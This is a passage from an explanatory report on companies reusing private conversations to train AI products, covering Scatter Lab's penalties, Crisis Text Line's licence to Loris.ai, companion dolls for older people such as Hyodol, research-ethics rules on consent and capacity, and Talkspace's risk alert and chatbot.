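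The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290) per person. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. No report of an appellate ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

Two later Supreme Court decisions might help the company, though neither case is closely similar. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) overturned a ruling in favour of mobile phone customers who wanted their provider to stop pseudonymising their data for purposes such as research. That case concerned whether customers could refuse pseudonymisation, whereas Scatter Lab's users complained that their messages had not been properly protected. In December the court held that people whose data leaked in a hack could not claim compensation for anxiety alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's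 *Personal Information Leaked in Hacking... Mere Anxiety Not Subject to Compensation*. Scatter Lab could argue that its users also suffered no concrete damage. The users can reply that the company itself, rather than a hacker, chose to use their private messages and send some to strangers.

### How large the penalties were

The Commission's fine came to about 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users, or one won for roughly every 90 messages. The fine alone seems unlikely to deter a company that wants a large number of intimate conversations, particularly if the alternative is to ask every user and every partner for permission.

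The rate was not unusual for the Commission, however. It later fined the payment company Kakao Pay about 6 billion won for passing the data of some 40 million people to Alipay, and a Seoul court upheld the fine in June 2026 (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The fine came to about 150 won a person. In that case the Commission also ordered Alipay to destroy a model, which IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* regards as the point at which the Commission's enforcement gained real force. The decision to discard Iruda's model, by contrast, was Scatter Lab's own.

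The damages were much higher per person than the fine. The lowest award, 100,000 won, matched what a Seoul court gave each of 2,400 members of the shopping site Interpark after a hack (Han, *Interpark Personal Information Leak Incident, Court Orders "Compensate 100,000 Won Each"*). The court in the Scatter Lab case awarded damages only to people who had sued, so even if all of the roughly 400 original plaintiffs had received the maximum, the total would have been 160 million won. Paying the lowest award to all 600,000 users would have cost 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the fine.

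## Crisis Text Line and software for customer service

Scatter Lab took a vague phrase in its privacy policies as permission to build a chatbot. Crisis Text Line had made a far clearer commitment, promising in 2016 that nobody would use its data commercially. Less than two years later, it licensed its texters' conversations to a company with the same chief executive.

### From the promise to the licence

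The promise appeared on a question-and-answer page for academics who wanted to study the helpline's conversations, and the same page invited researchers to apply for data. Reierson, who reconstructed these events from archived web pages, emails and public records, quotes the page as saying that the helpline would "NEVER share data" for commercial use. Its answer to whether it was selling the data included the words "Never ever ever". Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* (2022) left out the reference to commercial use, which makes the promise sound broader than it was.

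By 29 July 2017 the page redirected visitors to a statement of the helpline's "data philosophy", which did not include the promise. On 3 August the helpline told its ethics committee that it would close its data-sharing programme for outside academics at the end of September. Loris.ai was formed as a for-profit company on 16 November, and on 10 January 2018 it got a licence to use the helpline's de-identified transcripts.

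This sequence looks like preparation for a commercial deal, but the helpline may have removed the page simply because it was ending the academic programme. Pisani and colleagues reported that the programme had cost about $900,000 and taken more staff time than expected. Reierson has asked the helpline to release the documents that would show which explanation is correct.

Few texters probably read a page meant for academics, but it also told volunteers, and the university boards that had to approve each study, what the limits were. Nothing published shows that the helpline kept conversations from the period of the promise out of the licence.

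Loris used its access for about two years, until early 2020. That June, employees brought the board serious complaints about the state of the organisation. boyd, who then became the board's chair, recalls that data practices were among the complaints but not the main ones. The board froze the agreement with Loris and put off a decision on it until 2022, when it expected to have a new chief executive in place. It also arranged three audits, covering privacy and security, data governance, and ethics and bias.

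Reierson, a volunteer since April 2020, objected from inside the organisation. The helpline dismissed him in August 2021. In Audacy's *Former Crisis Text Line employee discusses controversy*, he denied breaking its code of conduct and said he was dismissed for sharing a paper that set out his concerns.

The news site Politico exposed the arrangement on Friday 28 January 2022. The helpline defended itself over the weekend in an open letter and a series of tweets, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. On Monday, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, asked the helpline in a letter to stop. That evening the helpline announced the end of the arrangement, a question its board had left open for some 18 months.

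In that announcement, Crisis Text Line described a "request" that Loris delete the data. Three years later, Trujillo wrote that the charity had "required" Loris to return or delete it. Neither statement says whether Loris did so.

### What Loris sold

In boyd's account, the idea for Loris came from volunteers who kept telling the board that their crisis training also helped them at work and at home. Nancy Lublin, then the helpline's chief executive, proposed selling similar training to companies. The board refused to give Loris full access to the helpline's systems. According to boyd, Loris could use the de-identified data only to develop models for training people in ways that would benefit mental health generally.

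Loris was offering customer-service software by March 2018, two months after it got the licence. In a talk at Google, Lublin described a "Grammarly for emotion", referring to the program that corrects people's writing. According to Vice, the Loris website advertised software to "boost empathy AND bottom line", with testimonials from the ride-hailing company Lyft and the meal company Freshly. The software gauged a customer's mood and helped the agent compose a suitable reply.

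Loris has described its move from training videos to AI as typical of a young company. That is a fair defence of changing a business plan, but the charity had shared the data for a specific purpose. If boyd describes the agreement correctly, either Loris went beyond it or the board interpreted "training" very broadly. The charity's management is very unlikely to have missed the change, since Lublin ran both organisations when they made the agreement.

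In August 2021 Loris was still crediting the helpline in its advertising. According to the BBC, it said the intelligence at the core of its AI was "drawn from analysing nearly 200 million messages". This number is hard to reconcile with the charity's statement that Loris had accessed no data since early 2020. The helpline had exchanged 219 million messages by January 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Its total number of conversations rose from about 1.7 million in January 2018 to 6.7 million four years later. At an even pace, it would have exchanged roughly 140 million messages by early 2020.

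Loris's figure is much closer to the total number of messages the helpline had exchanged by the time of the advertisement. The company may have borrowed the charity's latest total to impress customers, counted analysis that the charity had done itself, or had access for longer than the charity says. Loris also told Politico that its AI had "evolved" to include e-commerce and other business data. It had a reason to exaggerate the role of the crisis messages when selling software and to play it down when speaking to journalists, so neither statement shows how much the messages contributed.

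### Who stood to gain

The charity kept a significant share in Loris and the right to a seat on the company's board. It could have collected dividends or sold the stake, and Santa Clara University's *Crisis Data* adds that the charity was to receive part of the profits from the software. Reierson objects that Lublin was in effect making a deal with herself. The charity's board did debate and approve the creation of Loris, but Lublin was the person best placed to tell the board about any problem, and she also ran the company that would benefit.

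Trujillo says the charity ultimately made no financial gain, and its accounts are consistent with that. Crisis Text Line's *Consolidated Financial Statements with Supplementary Information* (2020) treats Loris as a subsidiary in 2018, when it raised $2 million by issuing shares and spent about $1 million. Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements* (2022) lists Loris as an investment with a book value of $53 at the end of both 2019 and 2020, and has no separate revenue entry for income from it. The book value does not show what a buyer might have paid for the stake. The charity also agreed to the deal partly because it hoped to make money, and not making any does not change what it did with the transcripts.

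Crisis Text Line's board was right to think about the long term, but the helpline was not about to close. Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users* contrasts an income of $2.6 million in 2017 with $49 million in 2020. The 2017 figure counts only new contributions. The charity was also spending gifts from earlier years, and it ended 2017 with net assets of $20.8 million, nearly twice what it had spent that year. Some of this money came with restrictions from donors, and boyd describes funders who constantly pressed charities to find other income. The board had also turned down worse options, including offers to buy the data outright. By the end of 2020, the charity had net assets of $62 million and much less reason to keep even a frozen agreement with Loris.

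### "Anonymised" and "public"

The charity's first defence was that it had removed personal details from the data and let Loris use the data only in a secure environment that the charity controlled. To show that outsiders trusted its methods, it cited the privacy group EPIC, which had called it "a model steward of personal data" (*The Verge*, 2022, in an extract republished by EPIC). It also cited the paper by Pisani and colleagues.

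Neither EPIC's endorsement of Crisis Text Line nor that of Pisani and colleagues covered Loris. EPIC wrote its letter in 2018 to support the helpline's application for access to phone locations in emergencies. It explained that it had relied on a conversation about academic research, had not done a technical review and had heard nothing about Loris. Pisani and colleagues wrote only about non-commercial research.

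EPIC objected to the commercial use itself, so its argument would hold even if nobody could trace a message to its author. It added that no statement in the terms of service could fix the problem. The charity can reply that a texter loses nothing when software is trained on an untraceable sentence, which is a reasonable answer about privacy but doesn't address trust. A person who hears that crisis messages end up in sales software may decide not to text at all, however thoroughly identifying details were removed. Carr asked the helpline to end the arrangement "to preserve the integrity of mental health hotlines".

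The charity also says that its relationship with Loris was "open and public". Loris did advertise the relationship on its website, but a suicidal teenager would have had no reason to visit the website of a customer-service company. Even the charity's own ethics advisers say they did not know about it.

### Whether a link can be informed consent

The charity told the BBC that all texters consented to its terms. A person's first message triggered an automatic reply that read "By texting further with us, you agree to our Terms" and linked to a very long document, so people agreed by continuing to ask for help.

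Someone who opened the terms during the academic pilot would have read about a formal process for sharing data with "researchers at universities and other institutions". Under the terms, this typically happened when it would improve the service for texters. Reierson points out that the same terms gave the helpline broad ownership and control of the data for any purpose. A careful reader could have accepted the sharing with researchers without guessing that the ownership terms would allow the data to be used for customer-service software.

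The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published the paper by Pisani and colleagues in January 2019. Reierson set out his objections in a 13-page open letter to the journal in November 2021, before Politico's story. The journal printed a shortened version of the letter in December 2024 and replies from Pisani and colleagues and from the charity in January 2025, along with Eysenbach's account.

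Reierson argued that consent to research requires more than agreeing to terms of service, especially when some texters are children or adults under guardianship. In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) accepted that the terms could have been simpler. They defended the link to the terms as an appropriate way to *inform* texters at the time, and relied on university review boards to protect texters. Eysenbach agreed with critics that texters couldn't be expected to read the terms, but thought a review board should assess the risk. He suggested that the charity's "cardinal mistake" may have been to rule out commercial sharing and then change course, assuming that people who accept research use of their data will also accept commercial use.

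This defence works reasonably well for the academic studies, each of which needed a review board's approval. It does not apply to the Loris licence, because no one has described any such review of it. Even for research, the defence has been weakening. Eysenbach himself cites a 2024 paper in which Herington, Li and Pisani argue that removing identifiers may not be enough to excuse researchers from asking vulnerable people for permission.

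In Trujillo's reply, only the charity still treats acceptance of the terms as consent. It has since added a short, plain-language summary at the top of the terms. This helps people who have the time and calm to read it, but they must still accept the terms or go without help. Jennifer King, the privacy researcher, told Politico that the helpline might have legal consent but not "meaningful, emotional, fully understood" consent.

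An essay excerpted from WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* offers a test: would people have kept texting if the automatic reply had said that a for-profit subsidiary would use the conversation to build a customer-support tool? Some probably would have, because they urgently needed an answer. Others might have stopped, and a helpline has good reason to fear any message with that effect.

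This is the best argument against demanding full consent during a crisis. boyd makes a related one: the helpline sometimes sends emergency services to a texter who has not agreed to it, because a life is at stake. These arguments justify acting without consent to help someone in danger, but nobody was in danger because a retailer's support staff lacked a better way to judge customers' moods. If a person is too distressed to decide about a commercial licence, the helpline should not treat their next message as a decision. The link could serve as notice, and perhaps as a contract, but it could not be informed consent to Loris.

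The transcripts also contained the words of volunteers. Unlike the people texting, they were not in crisis, and they went through training before they began, so the helpline could easily have explained the licence and asked for their consent. Trujillo says that volunteers had to accept the general privacy policy, which disclosed that the helpline might share anonymised data with researchers. Reierson asked the legal department in July 2022 whether it considered this consent to research, and got no answer. Trujillo says the helpline wrote separate terms for volunteers in 2021, but Reierson found them posted in October 2022, for the first time to his knowledge.

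### What the ethics committee was not told

Crisis Text Line had a data ethics committee with 15 members from 13 institutions, which on paper was better ethical oversight than most technology companies had. But the committee's chair, Bob Filbin, was the helpline's chief data scientist, and the charity's executives had the final say on the committee's recommendations.

According to Reierson, committee member Megan Ranney said that the helpline had not told members about its part in creating Loris or about the removal of the 2016 promise. In their reply, Pisani and colleagues wrote that nobody on the data advisory board "had a role in or even knew about Loris.ai". In the journal's *Correction* (2024), however, Filbin and Shairi Turner, the helpline's chief medical officer, conceded that they knew of the licence when the 2019 paper was submitted. One of the two chaired the board and also signed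 the reply, so its statement is accurate only if the chair is not counted as a member. None of the authors reported a financial stake in Loris.

Trujillo correctly stresses that Loris did not exist during the academic pilot. Eysenbach notes that the sharing with Loris became public after the journal had published the paper, but Loris had already held its licence for a year when the paper appeared.

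The paper says that the helpline considered setting up a separate company to manage data sharing and "opted not to pursue" the idea. Reierson thinks this contradicts the existence of Loris. The rejected company would have handled researchers' access, so the statement may be literally true. Still, a reader in 2019 would have thought that the charity had no spin-off using its data.

Eysenbach calls the committee "exemplary" and says that independence is the key. Most members seem to have been independent, since they were unpaid and worked elsewhere. The weakness was that they reviewed only what Crisis Text Line sent them. They could reject a university project because it served a business, but they had no right to see an agreement that Crisis Text Line itself made with a business. Filbin could have told them about such an agreement, but they would have been judging his employer's decision.

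### Carr's referral

On 22 March 2022, Carr wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, asking it to investigate how the helpline obtained consent. Reierson attributes this request to the FCC, but the letter he cites came from Carr alone.

No FTC case against the charity or Loris was publicly known by early December 2026. The agency often investigates in private, so it may have looked into the matter and dropped it. The law it uses against deceptive practices mainly covers organisations run for profit, which would have made a case against the charity difficult. The agency could have pursued Loris, but the texters had made their agreement with the charity. Carr had become the FCC's chairman by July 2025, when he issued the *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2025) on the national 988 lifeline, but the FCC has no general power over what a charity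 does with its transcripts.

No authority is publicly known to have ruled on whether the licence was lawful, checked that Loris deleted the data or examined the software it had built. The charity has made some changes of its own. For example, a review board has overseen its in-house research since 2023.

People who texted Shout, a British helpline that runs on Crisis Text Line's software, had stronger protection from the start. Shout told the BBC that it shared only anonymised data with the American charity, under a contract that allowed the charity to use the data only to provide and improve the platform for Shout's service. Both organisations say that none of the British data went to Loris.

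## Research ethics and a companion doll for older people

Crisis Text Line's ethics committee reviewed university projects but never saw the licence to Loris. A similar gap between research and commerce affects older people's conversations with companion devices. Hyodol is a soft talking doll made to look like a seven-year-old child. South Korean local governments give it to older people who live alone. It greets them when they come home, reminds them to eat and take their medicine, and tells them it loves them.

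Use of the Hyodol doll has grown quickly. Kim's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone* (2021) reported about 3,000 dolls in 50 local governments, and Aju Daily reported about 7,000 users in 2023. By June 2026, the maker counted around 14,500 dolls in use, including those in nursing homes and privately owned ones, according to Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). That same month, 구's *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (2026) reported 185 local governments but only about 500 dolls. That doll count is far below even the 2021 total, so it is probably an error or a narrower count.

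### What the doll records

The 2021 version of the doll had seven sensors, a microphone on its chest and a detector that registered when the user moved about or went out. It sent information daily, directly to the user's children and social worker. Newer dolls can converse using ChatGPT. They also monitor users' mental state and report to care workers which users need help, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025).

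Many users have few people to talk to. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78, became severely depressed after back surgery and now prefers the doll to people. "When I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt," she told the news agency AFP. Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026), in *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, also found emotional warmth and attachment among users. An attached user may find it hard to refuse a new use of her data if she thinks she could lose the doll by refusing.

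Hyodol's chief executive told AFP that the company uses voice recordings only internally, to train the doll's own chatbot. Users agree in advance to share certain health-related recordings with welfare workers, such as those about sleep, mood, meals and pain. It is unclear whether users separately agree to the training.

According to the company, this is reuse within one product and benefits the doll's own users. Speech software often performs poorly on older voices, so recordings of users could help the doll understand them better. The doll may also help its users. When researchers surveyed 42 users over six months, the average depression score fell from 5.76 to 4.69 out of 15, although a before-and-after survey cannot show that the doll caused the change.

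The chief executive's statement concerns voice recordings, but a doll that answers through ChatGPT must also send some version of the user's words to a model that OpenAI built. OpenAI says it does not by default train on data from businesses that build on its models, so this transfer is not evidence of unrelated reuse. The user still depends on the promises of two companies she may never have heard of.

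### What similar services permit

ElliQ is a lamp-like companion for older people in the United States. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) does not mention AI training, but it lets the company use personal information, including the content of conversations, to improve the service and to develop "new services and features for our Users". That wording would not cover a product for other people. But the policy also lets the company share anonymised information with partners, universities and advertisers, and does not limit what they do with it.

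People accept the ElliQ policy by using the device. After they stop using it, the company keeps their personal information for at least six years and may then store it in anonymised form, though it promises to delete the information of anyone who withdraws consent. The company considers ElliQ to be outside the scope of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, but promises to follow the law's rules as far as it reasonably can.

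A phrase such as "improve our Services" in a policy can cover two different uses of a person's conversations. Berlinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building a Companion* that robots like ElliQ learn from repeated interactions with one user as well as from data introduced during development. If the device remembers that a user's sister is called Ruth, it serves that user. Training a model on conversations about Ruth and selling that model to other people is a different use.

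Home care agencies use Sensi.AI's device, which mainly listens, to monitor clients' homes for signs of trouble. Longreads (2026) describes how Steven Blum uses it to watch over his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. The device picks up coughs, toilet flushes and "snippets of private conversations". Blum asks for his father's consent, but it is unclear how well his father can understand what he is agreeing to.

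The licence in Sensi.AI's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) is broader than ElliQ's. It allows the company to use de-identified recordings and transcripts to improve its models and to "develop new products and services", with no time limit. The clause probably concerns sales calls, because the terms define the licensed material mainly around an AI agent that Sensi.AI sells to care agencies for cold-calling possible customers. But the definition is loosely drafted, and it ends by including material resulting from the use of "the Services", which include home monitoring. On the broadest reading, Sensi.AI could use recordings from an older person's home to develop its cold-calling agent.

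There is no public evidence that it has done so. The wording Sensi.AI suggests agencies give to users is also narrower, mentioning only providing the service and "reasonable quality assurance purposes". The archive clearly matters to the company. *Home Care Has Been Flying Blind for Decades* (Gubes, 2026), by the company's founder, discusses lessons from "seven years of real-world audio data" about keeping older people safe. That is a closely related use, and Gubes has good reason to learn from past emergencies.

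Naver, the Korean internet company, runs CareCall, which phones older people living alone to ask about their meals, sleep and health. In 2022, its researchers described how they used a language model to generate training dialogues and had people check the results. Naver could therefore start the service without data from real calls with older people, but this doesn't tell us what it does with the calls it has recorded since.

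### Why unrelated reuse would be hard to detect

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a company training an unrelated product on older people's care logs. This is only weak evidence that it does not happen. Scatter Lab's reuse of conversations came to light through its own chatbot, and Loris advertised the source of its data. But a voice product trained on a doll's recordings might just become better at understanding older people, and no user would recognise her own contribution.

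Few people could see the whole process. A local government chooses the doll, a care worker reads the reports and the maker holds the recordings. A relative may not know that the doll records anything, and a user with dementia may forget that it does. An employee of the maker could find out that the recordings are being reused, but may see nothing to report if the privacy policy allows "new products".

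### When American rules count data use as research on people

Research ethics has dealt for decades with people who find it hard to refuse, so it might seem to fill this gap. Its basic American text is the Belmont Report of 1979, which a national commission wrote after government researchers left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis.

The Belmont Report sets out three principles. *Respect for persons* means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. *Beneficence* means doing as much good and as little harm as possible. *Justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, and the report warns against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

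*Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Yoo et al., 2024) analysed 870,000 log entries from 64 users of the Hyodol doll over 60 days. The logs recorded actions such as stroking the doll or playing a song, but no conversations. For 51 of the users, interaction fell sharply within three weeks. The 13 who interacted more were about five years older on average and reported spending more time alone. The sample is small, but if conversations follow the same pattern, the doll's most isolated users would supply much of any training set. This would raise a concern about justice, because they would bear most of the burden of a product they might never use.

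The researchers read a consent form to each participant, collected signatures and anonymised the data. A board at Kookmin University in Seoul reviewed the "secondary analysis" of the logs. The approval number suggests that this happened in April 2023, four years after the last log and nine months after the team submitted its paper. An earlier approval may have covered the original collection. If none did, the review came too late to change what the researchers recorded.

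In the United States, the Common Rule turns the Belmont principles into regulation. It applies to research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it; or
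- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Private information includes anything a person provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay private. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. The definition includes biological samples on the same terms.

De-identified data therefore usually fall outside the rule. Federal guidance treats coded data the same way if they were not collected for the study and the researchers cannot get the key, for example because an agreement with its holder forbids it. The rule also does not count dead people as human subjects, which matters for a doll whose users are often around 80.

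Even identifiable information can qualify for an exemption when researchers reuse it. They do not need consent under the Common Rule if any of these conditions holds:

- the information is publicly available;
- the researchers record it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, and they neither contact nor re-identify them;
- HIPAA already regulates their use of the information for research, health care operations or public health;
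- they work for or on behalf of a federal agency, using information that the government collected for other purposes, and comply with certain privacy laws.

Two further exemptions cover storing and reusing identifiable information under broad consent, in which a person agrees once to a described range of future uses. Both require a limited review by the board.

If no exemption applies, the board can still waive consent. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, and it must need both the waiver and identifiable information to be practicable. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the researchers should inform them afterwards where appropriate. A board cannot waive consent for people who have refused broad consent to the same kind of reuse.

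These exceptions have a sensible purpose. Researchers who study old hospital records to find a drug's side effects often cannot trace every patient, and asking only those they can trace might distort the results. But the exceptions are based on the assumption that the main danger is exposure of personal information. They offer less protection to people who object to the purpose their data is used for, which was the central complaint in the dispute over research consent at Crisis Text Line.

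The Common Rule usually does not cover product development by companies. A company spending its own money has no federal grant that would make the rule apply, and training a product for sale is not normally meant to produce generalizable knowledge. Separate federal rules cover privately funded trials of drugs and medical devices, but a general voice product is neither. Maryland applies the federal standards to research on people regardless of who funds it, but a company there could still argue that it is developing a product and not doing research.

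### What the medical declarations add

The World Medical Association, which represents national associations of doctors, publishes two declarations with further requirements. The declarations are ethical standards, not laws, but many journals and review boards rely on them.

The Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, covers medical research involving people, including research on their identifiable data. It requires researchers to obtain free and informed consent for the storage and foreseeable secondary use of identifiable or re-identifiable data. If consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain, an ethics committee must first approve the secondary research. The American exemptions contain no such general requirement.

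In the 2024 text, vulnerability can depend on a person's situation and change over time. The text allows research with people in particularly vulnerable situations only if the work responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from the results. Researchers must also show that they could not do the study with less vulnerable people, or that excluding this group would worsen its disadvantages. A project to help dolls recognise signs of a stroke could meet these conditions.

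An unrelated voice product could not, but it would probably fall outside the Declaration of Helsinki anyway because it is not medical research. The declaration offers less guidance on projects further removed from the user's health.

The 2016 version of the Declaration of Taipei addresses more of these issues. It covers health databases with multiple and indefinite uses, including uses other than research. A doll's archive of sleep, mood, meals and pain closely resembles such a database. Consent is valid only if people have been adequately informed about the database's purpose, risks and governance, and about who may have access to it. They must also be told about any commercial use and about transfers to other institutions. If the operator will make the data non-identifiable, it must warn people that they may be unable to find out what happens to their data or to withdraw.

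The Declaration of Taipei also requires an independent ethics committee to approve the database and each use of it, and to check whether the original consent was sufficient for the new use. The declaration's weakness is that a company breaks no law by ignoring it.

### Consent when a person has dementia

All these rules rely on consent, but a researcher cannot tell from a diagnosis of dementia whether a person can give it. Decision-making capacity concerns a specific decision at a specific time. Clinicians generally ask whether the person can understand the relevant information, see how it applies to them, weigh the options and express a choice.

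Mrs Han, a hypothetical user, has mild dementia. She may be able to decide that she wants the doll, because she has held it and knows she likes its company, but she may not understand that a company could keep her words and use them to build a product for strangers. In that case, her consent to the doll is valid but does not cover the use of her words for training.

Capacity can also fluctuate. Mrs Han might follow an explanation in the morning and lose track of it by evening, and an infection could confuse her for a week. A researcher should choose a time when she is thinking clearly, check her understanding and ask again later. A single acceptance screen, set up on the day a care worker delivers the doll, includes none of these steps.

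Before deciding that Mrs Han lacks capacity, the researcher should try to support her in making her own decision. The United Nations disability convention requires states to provide people with the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. In the case of a doll, the researcher might play Mrs Han a recording of herself and explain in two sentences who else would use it, with a friend in the room. Reading the form aloud, as Yoo and colleagues did, is a modest example of such support.

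Some people will be unable to consent even with support. Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Robot Design Considerations for Individuals Suffering from a Neurodegenerative Disease*, point out that people with reduced cognitive capacity may be unable to consent to data collection for training assistive devices. They recommend consent from a proxy, who decides on the person's behalf, or an advance directive, which records the person's wishes while they can still express them.

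American researchers need a "legally authorized representative", and state law determines who that is. Authority over somebody's bank account or medical treatment does not always include research. A good proxy tries to decide as the person would have, and considers the person's interests if their wishes are unknown. Mrs Han's daughter might know that her mother hated advertising. But the daughter may also depend on the doll's daily reports, which would make it awkward to refuse its maker.

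An advance directive avoids that conflict only if it is specific enough. It would be wrong to read "I want to help dementia research" as permission to build a sales tool. Few people write directives about recordings of their conversations.

Even when a proxy has agreed, the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to seek assent, meaning the person's own agreement, from anyone who can give it despite lacking capacity, and to respect a refusal. If Mrs Han turns the doll to face the wall whenever someone mentions recording, the researchers should treat that as a refusal.

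In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a stricter limit. Research that would normally need consent can include a person who lacks capacity only if it is connected with the condition that impairs them or with its treatment. A proxy's approval could not make an unrelated voice product acceptable under that test. This is a better rule for the doll than relying on proxies alone, because it does not depend on a tired relative to refuse unrelated uses.

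Sylvester and colleagues also suggest federated learning, in which each device trains on its own recordings and sends back only changes to the model. This reduces the risk of leaks, but the model still learns from Mrs Han's words, so she, or someone acting properly for her, must agree to the purpose.

### Children's assent and asking again

The Common Rule's extra protections for children require a parent's permission. They also require the child's assent if the review board judges the children capable of giving it, based on their age, maturity and psychological state. Assent must be affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not given it. One parent's permission can be enough for low-risk research, but both parents must normally agree if the risk is greater and the child will not benefit directly. These rules are separate from the consumer law that requires some online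 services to get parental consent.

As with dementia, the decision should match what the person can understand. A ten-year-old can probably understand that a toy keeps what she says and that adults will listen to it. She is less likely to understand that a model could remain in use when she is 30. Asking for her assent respects her current view, while her parent judges the long-term consequences.

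The parent's decision should not be permanent. Under federal guidance, if researchers are still using identifiable information when the child reaches adulthood, they must get the new adult's consent unless the board waives this requirement. The Declaration of Taipei similarly calls for reasonable efforts to ask anyone who gains or regains capacity about continued storage and use. The best time to ask most people with dementia is early, before the illness progresses, while a child's best opportunity to decide comes later, perhaps after a developer has already trained the model.

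The extra protections for children have a large gap, because the exemption for secondary research also covers children's data. Researchers who record information from a child's conversation without identifying details need neither parental permission nor the child's assent.

### Five years of recordings

Suppose a doll like Hyodol has spent five years in American homes and its maker has kept every conversation. A university laboratory wants to use the recordings to build software that takes restaurant orders by phone. The laboratory has a federal grant and plans to publish its methods, so the Common Rule applies.

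The laboratory must first determine whether its work would involve human subjects. The conversations are private information, and many contain names, addresses or family stories. The maker could remove these details, replace each user's name with a code and agree never to release the key. The university might then conclude that the project involves no human subjects and needs no consent. Recordings are harder to anonymize than transcripts because a familiar voice can identify the speaker, and a voice product needs the recordings.

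If the recordings remain identifiable, the laboratory needs consent or a waiver. A waiver would be hard to justify because the maker knows where its current users live, so they can be asked for consent. The laboratory could also pay older volunteers to read out restaurant orders. Those recordings would suit the product much better than conversations about bereavement.

It should therefore approach each current user, explain the restaurant software, and check the capacity of anyone who seems unsure. For those who cannot decide, it needs permission from an authorised representative and should respect any sign of refusal. It would be better to leave them out, because software that takes telephone orders doesn't need the words of people with dementia. It should remove the recordings of former users it cannot reach unless the board approves a waiver. Users who have died fall outside the Common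 Rule, but using their conversations for a purpose they never heard of would be hard to justify.

The doll has also recorded visitors. A grandson who was 14 in the first year is now an adult and can decide for himself. His younger sister needs a parent's permission and should also give her own assent if she is capable of it. If the laboratory cannot reliably separate their voices from their grandmother's, it should discard those passages.

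A company using its own money to build the same software from the same recordings could probably skip the ethics review. It would still have to respect the maker's contracts and privacy promises, because American regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers. Some states go further. Washington, for example, requires consent for many uses of consumer health data. In Europe the company would in practice need explicit consent, for the same reasons as in the case of the therapy app's sales assistant. In Korea the Scatter Lab decisions would make it risky to rely on a phrase such as "new service development".

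The company is free to follow the university's procedure. Independent review boards already assess privately funded drug trials for a fee, and one could assess this project. The company would have to let the board reject the project, and would need a way of asking users for consent that suits an ongoing service rather than a one-off study. Its managers might reasonably object that a competitor could skip the review and consent process and launch first.

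The company and the university could also divide the work so that no board examines the recordings. If the company trains the software and the university only studies its results, the university's researchers never handle identifiable information. A well-known study published in 2014 followed this pattern. Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether emotions spread between people, and published the findings with researchers linked to Cornell University. Cornell's board decided that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's professor had seen only the results.

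## Talkspace: therapy messages and a mental health model

Talkspace, founded in New York in 2012, connects patients with licensed therapists by text, audio and video. Like the imagined European therapy app, it has used patients' records to build a risk alert and a chatbot, though not the app's third product, a sales assistant. The company has told investors about this training, so nobody has to infer the reuse from a policy.

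Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told an investment conference in 2025 that the company had compiled "8 billion words, 140 million messages, 6.2 million assessments", according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. That averages about 57 words a message, which means many messages are whole paragraphs. A therapist who sees patients in an office might write only a few sentences after each session.

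### An alert for therapists

Talkspace's alert scans patients' messages for signs of suicide risk and notifies the therapist, who decides what to do. Cohen said on a TD Cowen (2026) podcast that therapists had used it since 2019. Talkspace's *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* summarises the published study of the alert, by Bantilan and colleagues (2021), which reported an "area under the curve" of 82.78 for individual sentences. This means the model has an 82.78 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen risky sentence higher than a randomly chosen safe one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

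In August 2025 Cohen told investors that the company had retrained the model on newer messages and that it was now 92% accurate, up from 83%. Accuracy normally means the share of answers that are correct. By that measure, if one message in 100 showed a risk of suicide, software that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate and miss every patient in danger. The old figure of 83% is so close to 82.78 that Talkspace may instead be calling the area under the curve "accuracy". Neither figure measures how many at-risk patients the alert misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

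Even so, this is about as closely related as a secondary use can be. Earlier patients' messages help therapists notice when current patients are in danger, and the retraining had a clinical reason, since the way people talk about suicide changes. Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs* reported that Talkspace is also working with Amazon Web Services on a model that checks therapy sessions for quality and risk. That model would serve patients too, although therapists might not welcome software that grades every session.

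### What went into Tee

Talkspace launched a chatbot called Tee on 9 June 2026. Any adult can use it for $19.99 a month after a free week (Talkspace, 2026). Software monitors the conversations for ten kinds of risk, including suicide, violence and abuse, and human clinicians can step in.

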